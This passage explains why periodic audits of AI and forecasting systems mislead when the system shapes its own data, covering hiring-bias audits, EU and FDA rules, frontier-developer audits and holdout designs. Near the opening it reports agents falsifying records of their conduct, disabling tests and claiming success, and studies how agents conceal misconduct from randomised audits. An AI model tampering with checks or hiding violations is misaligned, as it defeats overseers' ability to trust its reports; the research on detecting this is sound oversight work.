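None of these cases requires an agent that is trying to hide anything. Pythia's prompts got worse because each revision overcorrected the last, and the shopping agent in the example above learns from records that its own rule has shaped. In the Google result, the penalty applied to what the model wrote, so training reduced the penalized writing. Training on user ratings can similarly produce flattery in a model that has no plan to flatter.

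Agents have also tampered with records deliberately. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation falsified some records of their own conduct.

The coding sessions are harder to classify, because an agent that deletes a test and reports success may have summarised its work carelessly. But Zhang also found agents that acknowledged in their reasoning that they should not disable tests, then disabled them without telling the user. Researchers could separate carelessness from tampering by varying whether the agent expects a check. Careless summaries should be about as inaccurate either way, whereas the rate of tampering should change with what the agent expects reviewers to look at.

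Independent labels, frozen test sets and discarding stored lessons can correct an aimless feedback loop, because nothing in the system works against the correction, but an agent that tampers may adapt to these remedies. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) apply the economics of law enforcement to this case. A penalty deters misconduct if the expected penalty is greater than the gain, so if an auditor checks one task in 100, the penalty has to be more than 100 times the gain. If the evidence also survives concealment only one time in ten, the penalty has to be more than 1,000 times the gain, and if the evidence never survives, no penalty is large enough.

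Gans and Holden argue that rare audits can be enough to deter an agent from misconduct because developers decide how heavily training penalises it, provided that the evidence survives and the agent can't learn in advance which tasks the auditor will check. If an agent can erase the evidence, developers have to make concealment harder or make misconduct less rewarding, for example by giving credit for stopping. These results are theoretical and assume an agent that weighs gains against penalties. They also find that stronger auditing leads agents that still commit violations to hide them better. A company that doubles its audits and catches fewer violations therefore can't tell from that number alone whether its agents are behaving better or concealing more.

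## What bias audits and monitoring rules require auditors to measure

Few companies have to run random checks like those Gans and Holden analyse. Most legally required audits are simpler, and the best-studied example applies to hiring software in New York City.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates and substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. Employers may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also post a summary of the latest audit on their website and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law under a rule that took effect on 5 July 2023, according to the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

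The final rule, which DCWP (2023) published with an explanation of its purpose, sets out the calculation. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool selects, and

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group.

The auditor calculates this ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample.

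Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and the tool selects 200 men and 120 women. The selection rates are 20% and 12%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.60. As a rule of thumb, American regulators have long looked for discrimination when the ratio is below 0.8, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. DCWP's official FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law requires no specific action in response to the results. An employer could publish the 0.60 and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination would still apply.

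To calculate the ratio, the auditor needs to know only which groups the applicants belong to and what the tool decided. Nobody has to know how a rejected applicant would have done in the job, so selective labels, which distort accuracy tests in bail and lending, don't affect the ratio. But the ratio doesn't measure whether the tool picks good employees, since a tool that chose people at random would score close to 1.

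One commenter on the draft rule objected to this in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, arguing that an auditor can't assess bias without considering validity, which is how well the scores measure what they are supposed to measure. The commenter predicted "oversimplified, inaccurate and misleading results" and asked how anyone could audit a new tool that had no record of use. The final rule addresses that question by letting an employer that has never used a tool rely on other employers' data, and by letting an auditor use test data if there isn't enough real data.

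Employers that already use the tool may also rely on pooled data if they contribute their own. Pooling can hide a problem at one company. Suppose ten employers each use the same tool on 100 men and 100 women. Nine of them select 20% of both groups, while the tenth selects 20% of men and 10% of women. The tenth employer's ratio is 0.50, but the pooled ratio is 19% / 20% = 0.95, and all ten can publish that figure.

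### When discouraged applicants improve the ratio

Now suppose that half of the 1,000 women have had a career break. The tool selects only 4% of them, compared with 20% of everyone else, which gives the 120 women in the example above. Word gets round, and the next year women with career breaks don't apply:

| Year | Men applying | Men selected | Women applying | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
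|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 120 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 200 | 500 | 100 | 1.00 |

The tool hasn't changed and fewer women pass it, but the audit now shows perfect equality. The same sampling feedback loop drives non-native speakers away from speech recognition.

The published summary must give the number of applicants in each group, so a reader with both years' summaries would see that the number of women applying had halved. But employers have to post only the most recent audit, and nobody has to compare it with the previous one. A reader also couldn't tell from these numbers whether the tool had discouraged women from applying or a competitor had started offering them better jobs. If a group falls below 2% of the data, the auditor may omit its impact ratio, but the summary must still include its selection rate.

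The audit would detect some other loops. For example, if an employer kept retraining the tool on its own hires and women's selection rate fell from 12% to 10% to 8% while men's stayed at 20%, the ratio between them would fall from 0.60 to 0.50 to 0.40.

### Compliance and enforcement

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because employers have a lot of discretion over whether their software is covered. The rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that decides its tool isn't covered publishes nothing, and outsiders can't distinguish it from one that is ignoring the law.

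Nearly all the audits the investigators found had impact ratios above 0.8. That could mean that most hiring tools treat groups similarly, or that employers with worse results chose not to publish them. The published ratios are therefore poor evidence about hiring software in general.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while DCWP had found one, as *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that DCWP did little proactive enforcement, handled complaints inconsistently, and has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's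 recommendations. Better enforcement would produce more audits but would not change what they measure.

There is still a good case for an audit this simple. It is cheap because employers already have most of the records it needs. Using one formula makes results roughly comparable between tools and between years. Unlike a randomised audit, it doesn't require anyone to treat applicants differently for the sake of the test. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* argues that the law is valuable because employers must account for how their systems treat the people who actually apply for jobs. A ratio of 0.60 is a reason to investigate a tool even if nobody knows the cause. A rise from 0.60 to 1.00 is much weaker evidence that the tool has become fairer. The city could make such a change more informative at almost no cost by requiring each summary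 to include the previous years' figures.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act explicitly covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale or into use. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and address any remaining loops with appropriate measures.

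This clearly describes crime-forecasting software that learns from incidents found by the patrols it directs, but not a fixed credit model that causes defaults by raising interest charges, because that model has stopped learning. It's less clear whether a system "continues to learn" if its developer retrains it once a year and releases a new version. Article 10, on training data, partly fills this gap by requiring developers to examine their data for possible biases, especially where outputs influence later inputs. But both articles are about bias, and a feedback loop can do harm without it. For example, the credit model could harm every group of borrowers equally.

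Article 72 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to monitor it after sale by actively and systematically collecting and analysing data on its performance throughout its lifetime. The provider must use these data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Some of the data may come from deployers, the organisations that use the system. The article sets no interval for reviews. It also does not require a comparison with people whose cases were handled without the system, so the lender's monitoring could consist of a chart in which the forecast error halves every round.

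For most listed uses, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider also assesses its own compliance before sale, without an outside auditor. Authorities can demand documents later, but the Act requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for only six months unless a longer period is appropriate. In the Baltimore simulation, bias in the patrols grew over 300 days, so an investigator who arrived at the end might find the logs from the first months gone.

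The Act doesn't specify how to measure a feedback loop or how much reduction is enough. It leaves the technical detail largely to European standards, and a provider that follows the officially recognised ones is presumed to comply. Article 72 requires a written monitoring plan but leaves much of the plan's content to the European Commission. Whether anyone has to estimate a counterfactual will therefore depend on those standards and on what the Commission requires in the plan.

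None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws. There is no compliance record yet to compare with New York's.

### Medical devices in the United States

In September 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in real use. It asked which measures manufacturers and hospitals rely on, where they get the data and what prompts them to act when performance changes. The request imposed no new duties.

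Much of the FDA's inquiry concerned drift, in which performance changes because patients, equipment or clinical practice have changed. A hospital's performance figures can shift in the same way because doctors are acting on the device's predictions. The FDA came closest to this problem by asking how patterns of use and interactions with users affect performance over time. A useful answer would have to separate the two causes, since a manufacturer should correct a model for drift but not for changes caused by the model's successful alerts.

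The FDA already lets manufacturers of such devices submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they intend to make, how they will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again each time. This is a sensible way to avoid months of paperwork for every update, but it means that the versions that reach patients depend on the plan's tests.

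Suppose a plan allows the release of a retrained sepsis model whenever it predicts recent outcomes more accurately than the previous version did. The sepsis score that weakened its own warnings would pass this test every time, even though its later versions led to more cases of hypotension than the first. The standard practice of keeping test data separate from training data doesn't solve this if doctors acted on the old score in both sets. A manufacturer could write a better test into its plan, for example by comparing outcomes with those of patients for whom nobody saw a score.

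### Frontier developers and their own incident records

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, and similar laws in California and New York contain no such requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the law and whether its internal controls are adequate for compliance. The law also regulates auditors' access and the publication of results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

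Compliance here largely means that the developer has published a safety framework, followed it, assessed catastrophic risks and reported serious incidents. A company can pass these checks on its conduct while its evidence gets worse. For example, an AI that reviews agent logs may start to miss more misconduct. If the framework requires staff to investigate every log the AI flags, and they do, the auditor will still find full compliance. The auditor would discover the problem only by testing the AI reviewer or by asking whether the company's controls included such a test.

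In October 2026, when METR set out how it would assess risk at AI companies, it proposed examining whether a company's record of misbehaviour by its models understates the risk. Such records can be incomplete. Anthropic's first search for cybersecurity incidents, for example, missed one of the four.

An assessor can estimate how much a record omits by comparing two independent searches, much as biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking animals twice. Suppose one search finds 30 incidents and another finds 40, with 20 in common. The second search found two-thirds of the incidents known from the first, so its 40 are probably about two-thirds of the total, which gives

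30 × 40 / 20 = 60.

Together the searches found 50 incidents, so about ten are missing. This estimate will be too low if both searches tend to miss the same incidents. That may happen if they use the same AI model to read the logs or if an agent has deleted the evidence.

This kind of work needs access to more than a company's own account. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether the report's argument followed from its evidence, but they couldn't search the underlying records for incidents it had left out. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced a different arrangement, in which a METR team gets access similar to an employee's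 and publishes its results.

Deeper access has already led to a disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, though it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. But outsiders can check little of the reasoning. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

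How often auditors measure also matters, because an agent's memory or tools can change within days. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that assessors work inside companies continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Its proposed assessments cover the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security, and whether the models behave as intended.

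More frequent reports won't help much if nobody knows what to measure. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" AI safety is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish behavioural test scores for their models, but Cotra warns that training may only have taught the models to game those tests.

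## How periodic review goes wrong across the cases

Auditors can reach wrong conclusions about a system even when it isn't gaming any test. In most of the examples so far, a periodic output review measures something real, but the system has already affected the cases, outcomes or records that the review relies on.

| Case | What the system changes | What the reviewer sees | Resulting score | If the operator withdraws the system |
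|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime forecasts | Where officers look for crime | Discovered crime that matches the forecast | Too favourable | Patrols can move at once, but the skewed records stay until they expire |
| Bail and loan decisions | Whose outcomes exist | Only people released or funded | Wrong in either direction | Outcomes appear for new cases, never for old ones |
| Loan charges based on forecasts | Whether borrowers default | Forecast errors that shrink | Too favourable | New borrowers default less, but earlier defaults remain |
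| Sepsis alerts | Whether patients deteriorate | Predicted events that don't happen | Too harsh | More patients deteriorate again |
| Rules that withhold treatment | Whether patients survive | Deaths that confirm the forecast | Too favourable | Only later patients benefit |
| Recommendation feeds | What people see and whom they follow | More engagement | Too favourable | People keep following the accounts they found |
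| Assistants trained on ratings | The answers, and sometimes later training data | More thumbs-ups | Too favourable | The old model returns, but habits persist if the answers were reused |
| Agents with memory and tools | Notes, files and logs | Passed tests and reports of success | Too favourable | Deleting a bad rule leaves the records made under it |
| Hiring software | Who applies | Selection rates that converge | Too favourable | Discouraged applicants may not come back |

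The evidence for these rows varies in strength. The row on feeds draws on randomised experiments with real users, and the rows on assistants and agents draw partly on companies' own records. The rows on loan charges, treatment and hiring rely mainly on worked examples, and the row on crime forecasts relies mainly on simulations.

The score is usually too favourable because people's responses either make the prediction come true or remove failures from the record. Sepsis alerts are the exception, because doctors respond by preventing the predicted event, which can lower the score. A hospital group that withdrew every model whose accuracy fell by more than a set amount could therefore lose effective alerts and keep a rule that denied patients useful treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that doctors may also stop trusting a successful model because it seems to overstate risk. But a falling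 score doesn't prove that a model is succeeding, because the model may be bad.

The last column matters when reviewers try to measure a system's effect by switching it off for a while. This can work for sepsis alerts, because each new patient arrives unaffected by earlier alerts, although other changes in care during the same weeks could distort the comparison. It works badly for feeds and hiring software, because their effects on people can continue after the system is switched off.

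### A support agent whose score rises

Suppose a company's AI support agent receives 1,000 requests a month, 800 easy and 200 hard. It resolves 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, for a total of 720 + 80 = 800, or 80%. Customers with hard problems start to give up on it, and each month 25 fewer of them write in, although the same 1,000 problems still occur every month.

| Time | Hard requests received | Resolved | Score | Share of the 1,000 problems resolved |
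|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 200 | 800 of 1,000 | 80% | 80% |
| After 2 months | 150 | 780 of 950 | 82% | 78% |
| After 4 months | 100 | 760 of 900 | 84% | 76% |
| After 6 months | 50 | 740 of 850 | 87% | 74% |

The agent hasn't changed, but its score rises whenever the people who leave have problems it resolves less often than average. If everyone with a hard problem stopped writing in, the score would reach 90% and the agent would be resolving 72% of the original problems.

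The same arithmetic can make an improvement look like a failure. Suppose nobody gives up, but the company publishes a help page that solves 400 of the easy problems. The agent now resolves 440 of the remaining 600 requests (360 easy and 80 hard), so its score falls to 73%. But the agent and the help page together resolve 840 of the 1,000 problems, or 84%.

There is some evidence that customers do give up. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 3,566 customers and found that only 27% would be willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience. If the same 200 people had a hard problem every month and behaved this way, only about 36 would still be writing in by the fourth month, so the decline in the table is fairly slow by comparison. But people's stated intentions are a poor guide to their behavior. In the same survey, 49% said they would have used a chatbot if the company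 had offered one, but only 7% had used one in their latest contact with customer service.

Some customers who give up on the agent may also find help elsewhere. Gartner found that people were about three times as likely to use an outside AI tool as the company's own chatbot. The share of problems that customers eventually solved could therefore be higher than the 74% that the agent resolved in the example.

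A generous definition of success would raise the score from the start. Intercom, which sells a support agent called Fin, counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer was satisfactory or leaves without asking for more help. In the first month of the example, 120 customers with hard problems get no solution. If half of them left without asking for more help and were counted as resolved, the score would be 86% instead of 80%. Fin's rules exclude some of these cases, such as a customer who never replies to a clarifying question.

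### Larger samples, better graders and more frequent reviews

If a reviewer checks 100 tickets at random after six months, the score will be about 87%, with a margin of error of roughly seven percentage points. With 10,000 tickets gathered under the same conditions, the margin would be less than one point. The larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the share of received requests the agent resolves, but it still omits the 150 hard problems that no longer reach the company.

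Scoring every ticket has the same limit, because the scores leave out customers who never start a conversation. Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* recommends independent quality scores for all conversations, on the grounds that a vendor whose AI grades its own work has a conflict of interest. Independent scoring is a sensible precaution against biased grading, but it still leaves those customers out.

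Even a grader that made no mistakes would report 740 of 850. Measuring something else may change the verdict without removing the problem. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment at Alibaba that covered 680,676 support chats handled by 647 workers, some of whom supervised an AI agent. On the standardised chats that the agent could take, customers' ratings fell substantially, but the share who contacted support again about the same issue within seven days hardly changed. Only 17% of all chats in the study received a rating. A low rate of repeat contact is also ambiguous, because customers stop writing both when their problem is solved and when they give up.

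The Alibaba experiment had a proper comparison group, but it randomised workers rather than customers and lasted 17 days. A customer who stopped using support would have been missing from both groups. The experiment also found a benefit in the chats the agent couldn't handle, because workers with an agent could give those chats more attention. A review of the agent's own chats would have missed this benefit.

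More frequent review doesn't help much either. The support agent's score rises by about a quarter of a percentage point a week, but the margin of error on a week's 200 or so tickets is around five points. A weekly reviewer would have more trouble noticing the trend than someone who compared the first month with the sixth, and would see it as progress if they did notice it.

Fixed test cases are more useful. If the company kept a set of 800 easy and 200 hard requests and ran the agent on it every month, the score would stay at 80%. Comparing that with the live score of 87% would show that the requests had changed, not the agent. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends such a set for checking an AI judge, a model that grades another system's answers. It adds that fixed cases can't show whether the judge is still reliable on new cases, so clinicians should review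 those too.

The easiest improvement is to count requests by type. If hard requests fall from 200 to 50, reviewers should find out why, even if the success rates hold steady at 90% for easy requests and 40% for hard ones. Customers may have given up, but the company might instead have fixed the fault that was causing most of the hard problems. In that case, only 850 problems remain and 87% is the correct overall success rate.

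The company could also reach 87% by transferring 150 of the hard requests to its staff. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) describe this trade-off at the digital bank Nubank in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*. They note that a company can typically raise customer satisfaction with its agent by handing difficult cases and frustrated customers to staff. Nubank therefore also tracks the self-service rate, the share of support needs resolved without escalation to a person. In the example, the transfers would lower this rate to 740 of 1,000, or 74%, so the company could see their effect. But if 150 customers gave up without contacting the company, it would calculate the rate from the other 850 and get 87%.

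### Why past data can't reveal feedback

Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, proves that this kind of ambiguity can't always be resolved by collecting more of the same data. The simplest version of the argument uses the model

Y = μ(H) + βA + ε.

Here Y is the outcome, H is what the forecaster knows beforehand, and μ(H) is the expected outcome if nobody acts on a forecast. A is the action the forecast leads to, β is how strongly that action changes the outcome, and ε is random noise with an average of zero.

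In data from before deployment, A is always zero. The term βA disappears, so the data look the same for every value of β. After deployment, A is no longer zero, and a forecast f has an expected squared error of

E[(f − μ(H) − βA)²] + σ²,

where E means the average over all cases and σ² is the variance of the noise. This is the deployment risk, and it depends on β. No analysis of the earlier data, however large the dataset, can determine it without a further assumption about β.

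The lender whose forecasts cause defaults fits this model. Its old records show a default rate of 4%, so μ is 4%, and the action is a charge in proportion to the forecast. Suppose the lender's first forecast is 4%:

| β | Default rate in the old records | Default rate after the forecast | Forecast error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4% | 2% | 2 |
| 0 | 4% | 4% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 6% | 2 |
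| 1 | 4% | 8% | 4 |

A test on the old records would give the forecast a perfect result in all four rows.

Periodic reviews usually rely on data from after deployment, but a similar problem arises if the system always takes the same action in the same kind of case. The reviewer then observes only the sum μ(H) + βA and can't separate its two terms. If the lender forecasts 8% and 8% of borrowers default, μ could be 4% with β at 0.5, or 8% with β at zero. The forecasts cause half of the defaults in the first case and none in the second.

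The same goes for the support agent. Here Y is the number of hard requests in a month, and A = 1 while the agent is in use. The 50 hard requests in the last month could mean that customers still have 200 hard problems and the agent drives 150 customers away, or that they have only 50 and it drives nobody away.

Reviewers can still report a range, as auditors can for bail and lending. *agent-risk* (2026) applies the same approach to proposed changes in AI agents. For the support agent, the share of current problems resolved is between 74% and 87%, depending on how many of the 150 missing problems still exist.

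### When the better model on past data is worse in use

Companies often choose between models by comparing their errors on past data. Schmitt uses an example from financial markets to show that deployment can reverse the ranking. If many traders act on the same price forecast, their trades can use up the opportunity before the predicted move happens.

One model predicts the full signal, H. A more cautious one predicts a quarter of it, 0.25H. In general, a model that predicts cH leads to the outcome

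Y = H − γαcH + ε,

where α (alpha) measures how widely traders have adopted the model and γ (gamma) how strongly their trades push the outcome away from the forecast. With H scaled to have a variance of 1, the expected squared error is

(c(1 + γα) − 1)² + σ².

Schmitt sets γ to 1.35 and the standard deviation of the noise, σ, to 0.5. The formula then gives these errors:

| Adoption, α | Error of the full forecast, H | Error of the cautious forecast, 0.25H |
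|---|---|---|
| 0 (past data) | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.75 | 1.28 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.07 | 0.42 |

On past data, the cautious model's error is more than three times that of the full forecast. The ranking reverses once γα exceeds (1 − 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.6, at an adoption of about 0.44. At an adoption of 1, the full forecast's error is nearly five times that of the cautious model.

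The cautious model does better because it prompts smaller trades, which disturb the price less, and not because it contains better information about the market. A model that allowed for its own effect and predicted about 0.43H would do better still. Its error at an adoption of 1 would be 0.25, as low as the full forecast's error on past data.

These figures illustrate the mathematics and don't come from any real market, but Schmitt cites research showing that published trading signals tend to lose predictive power once they are widely known. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) examines a similar reversal in computer security, where an organisation can fix only some of its software flaws and needs a rule for choosing which. The usual test replays past attacks against each candidate rule, but attackers may respond differently to a new rule.

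### When ordinary evaluation is good enough

β can be estimated from the outcomes if the action varies at random. Suppose the lender sets charges for a random half of its borrowers as if it had forecast 4%, and for the other half as if it had forecast 8%. If 6% of the first group and 8% of the second default, a four-point difference in the forecast has caused a two-point difference in defaults, so β is 0.5. A recession would affect both groups, so it wouldn't be mistaken for the effect of the charges.

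Schmitt proves that an ordinary regression on such data recovers β, with an error bound that halves when the number of observations quadruples. The proof assumes that the outcome changes linearly with the action, but in real markets the effect of a trade on the price grows roughly with the square root of its size. An estimate based on small random trades would therefore overstate the effect of large ones.

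The smaller the effect, the more cases it takes to detect. *Actions Have Consequences* gives a formula for the minimum number of cases in each group,

N = 3.84 × (2s − s²) / (2d²),

where s is the sum of the two groups' outcome rates, d is the difference between them, and 3.84 is the threshold for significance at the 5% level. For default rates of 6% and 8%, this is about 1,250 borrowers per group. Even then, the test would detect the effect only about half the time, and raising that to 80% would take roughly twice as many. If β were only 0.05, the default rates would be 4.2% and 4.4%, and the minimum would be about 79,000 per group.

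Feedback that weak may not matter, though. Schmitt derives a limit on the difference between deployment risk and historical risk:

|deployment risk − historical risk| ≤ L × E[κ(H) × |A|].

L is how fast the measured error can grow as the outcome changes, κ (kappa) limits how far outcomes can move per unit of action, and |A| is the size of the action. If the lender measures error as the gap between the forecast and the default rate, L is 1. With a β of 0.05 and a forecast of 4%, feedback can change the error by at most 0.2 percentage points, so an ordinary test on past data is good enough for most purposes. With a β of 0.5, the limit is 2 percentage points, as large as the actual error in the lender's first forecast.

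The limit can be small because outcomes barely respond or because the system does very little. A complex model that controls a thousandth of a market may need no special audit, while a simple rule that sets prices for everybody may need one. But the limit depends on κ, which the old records don't contain, so the operator needs an experiment or a good reason to believe the response is weak.

Schmitt's limit also applies only to a single step in which the mix of cases stays the same as before deployment, so it doesn't cover feedback that builds up through retraining or customers who stop writing to a support agent. Because the limit concerns forecast error, a small difference in that error doesn't guarantee that the system does little harm.

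### Change from outside

Operators watch for drift in the data a model receives. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish a change in the cases themselves (covariate shift) from a change in how the cases relate to the outcomes (concept shift). Covariate shift occurs when hard requests to the support agent become rarer, and concept shift occurs when sepsis alerts make high-risk patients less likely to deteriorate. Knowing the kind of shift doesn't identify its cause, because either kind can come from the system or from outside it.

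Often both are at work. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, describe the data at time t as a mixture,

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − wₜ)D(θ) + wₜPₜ,

where D(θ) is the part that responds to the model θ, Pₜ is the part that changes for other reasons, and wₜ is the outside part's share. If w is zero, this is ordinary performative prediction.

Suppose half of the lender's borrowers have fixed charges, so the forecasts don't affect them, and a recession raises their default rate to 8%. The other half still default at 4% plus half the forecast. After enough retraining, the forecast settles at 8%, because

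0.5 × (4% + 0.5 × 8%) + 0.5 × 8% = 8%.

The original lender, which faced no recession and whose borrowers all responded to the forecasts, also ended up with a forecast of 8% and a default rate of 8%. Without the model, its default rate would have been 4%, and this lender's would be 6%. The final records are identical, although the forecasts add four percentage points to the original lender's default rate and two to this lender's.

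Lee and Zrnic show that an outside share makes retraining settle more easily, because each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most (1 − w)εβ/γ instead of εβ/γ. Here β and γ are the smoothness and curvature from the theory of performative prediction. But the stable model moves when outside conditions change. Lee and Zrnic simulated credit scoring using data on 30,000 people, with invented responses to the model. A larger outside share helped retraining if the outside part stayed fixed and hurt it if that part changed at random.

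Reviewers can't use the framework to work out how much of a change the model caused, because it takes w as given, but they can use it to spot unexpected changes. Under constant conditions, each rise in the original lender's forecast is half the one before, so a sudden jump means that either outside conditions have changed or borrowers have started to respond differently.

Lee and Zrnic also analyse a method that gives two halves of the population slightly different models at the same time. They use it to find models with lower deployment risk, but it could also help a reviewer. If the original lender forecast 7% for one random half of its borrowers and 9% for the other, the two halves' default rates would differ by one point even if a recession had raised both.

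Standard drift detectors flag any change, whatever its cause. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that temporarily replaces the model's predictions. The test divides cases into groups by the value of one feature, gives every case in a group the same prediction, and swaps the groups' predictions at regular intervals. If a type of case becomes more or less common depending on the prediction it receives, the predictions are probably the cause.

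In simulations, the test usually detected strong feedback, and it worked better when each prediction stayed in place longer. It became less sensitive as the ordinary model handled a larger share of cases. When there was no feedback, the false alarm rate was between 0% and 20%. The upper end is far above the 1% significance level that Gower-Winter and colleagues had set, though they consider the rate low. The test also requires giving some cases predictions that ignore almost everything known about them, which may be acceptable for a spam filter but would be hard to justify for patients with sepsis.

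## Audit designs that measure what would have happened otherwise

An operator can estimate what would have happened without a system by withholding it from randomly chosen people, places or periods. Easier designs, such as running a model without showing anyone its predictions, can detect some changes but don't measure the system's effect on the world.

### Holdout groups

A holdout group is a set of people or cases that the operator randomly selects to be handled without the system. Random selection makes the holdout group and the remaining group alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded. If their outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, the system is the likely cause.

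Suppose the company with the AI support agent assigns some customers to human staff from the day it launches the agent. Staff resolve 85% of easy requests and 60% of hard ones, and nobody gives up on them. These are the results for every 1,000 problems after six months:

| | AI agent | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems resolved | 720 of 800 | 680 of 800 |
| Hard problems that reach the company | 50 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
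| Hard problems resolved | 20 | 120 |
| Share of received requests resolved | 87% | 80% |
| Share of all problems resolved | 74% | 80% |

A reviewer who compared the share of received requests resolved would put the agent ahead by seven percentage points, although staff resolve six more of every 100 problems. So even with a holdout group, the company can reach the wrong conclusion if it divides by requests received. It needs a count of problems that doesn't depend on customers writing in, such as a log of failed payments or a survey of both groups. Without one, it can divide by the number of customers assigned to each group, because randomisation gives both groups about the same number of problems per customer.

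The number of problems needed in each group is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and d is the difference between them. The factor of 7.85 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level that detects a real difference 80% of the time. For rates of 74% and 80%, n is about 770. The company can get the same power by holding out about 400 problems and comparing them with 3,600 that the agent handles. Fewer customers then go without the agent, but the test needs 4,000 problems in total instead of 1,540, so it takes longer.

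Dividing by customers requires a larger sample. If a tenth of customers have a problem, the agent resolves 7.4 problems per 100 customers and staff resolve 8.0. Detecting that difference takes about 31,000 customers in each group, who would have about 3,100 problems, four times as many as before.

A holdout that starts late can give the opposite result. Suppose the company waits six months and then, without telling customers, transfers a random group of them to staff. The customers who gave up on the agent don't know that a person would now answer, so staff get only 50 hard requests. Staff resolve 680 + 30 = 710 of the 1,000 problems, or 71%, and the agent appears to be three points better.

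In the Alibaba experiment, the holdout group was made up of workers. Wang and colleagues compared 302 workers who supervised the AI agent with 345 who handled every chat themselves. They also had two weeks of data from before the agent started, so they could estimate its effect as

(after − before, with the agent) − (after − before, without it).

This removes lasting differences between the two groups of workers, as well as any change during August 2024 that affected both groups equally.

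The fall in customers' ratings depended on why a worker took over a chat from the agent. Workers preserved the quality of service when the problem was beyond the agent's abilities. They were less successful when monitoring software had flagged a frustrated customer, and in those chats they sent fewer messages and did less to find a solution. In Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, co-author Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu explains that workers put in less effort because they know how hard it is to rescue such a conversation. This explanation is less certain than the overall result because the reason for taking over wasn't randomised, and frustrated customers may have had harder problems to begin with. Alibaba gave the agent to all workers the day after the experiment ended, which left no holdout group for measuring longer-term effects.

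A holdout also fails if the people who most want the system refuse to go without it. When METR (2026) tried to measure how much AI tools speed up software developers, more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR believes this made the estimated speed-up too low. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered. A company can avoid such refusals by assigning customers itself, but consent is a harder issue in medicine.

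### Withholding a risk score from patients

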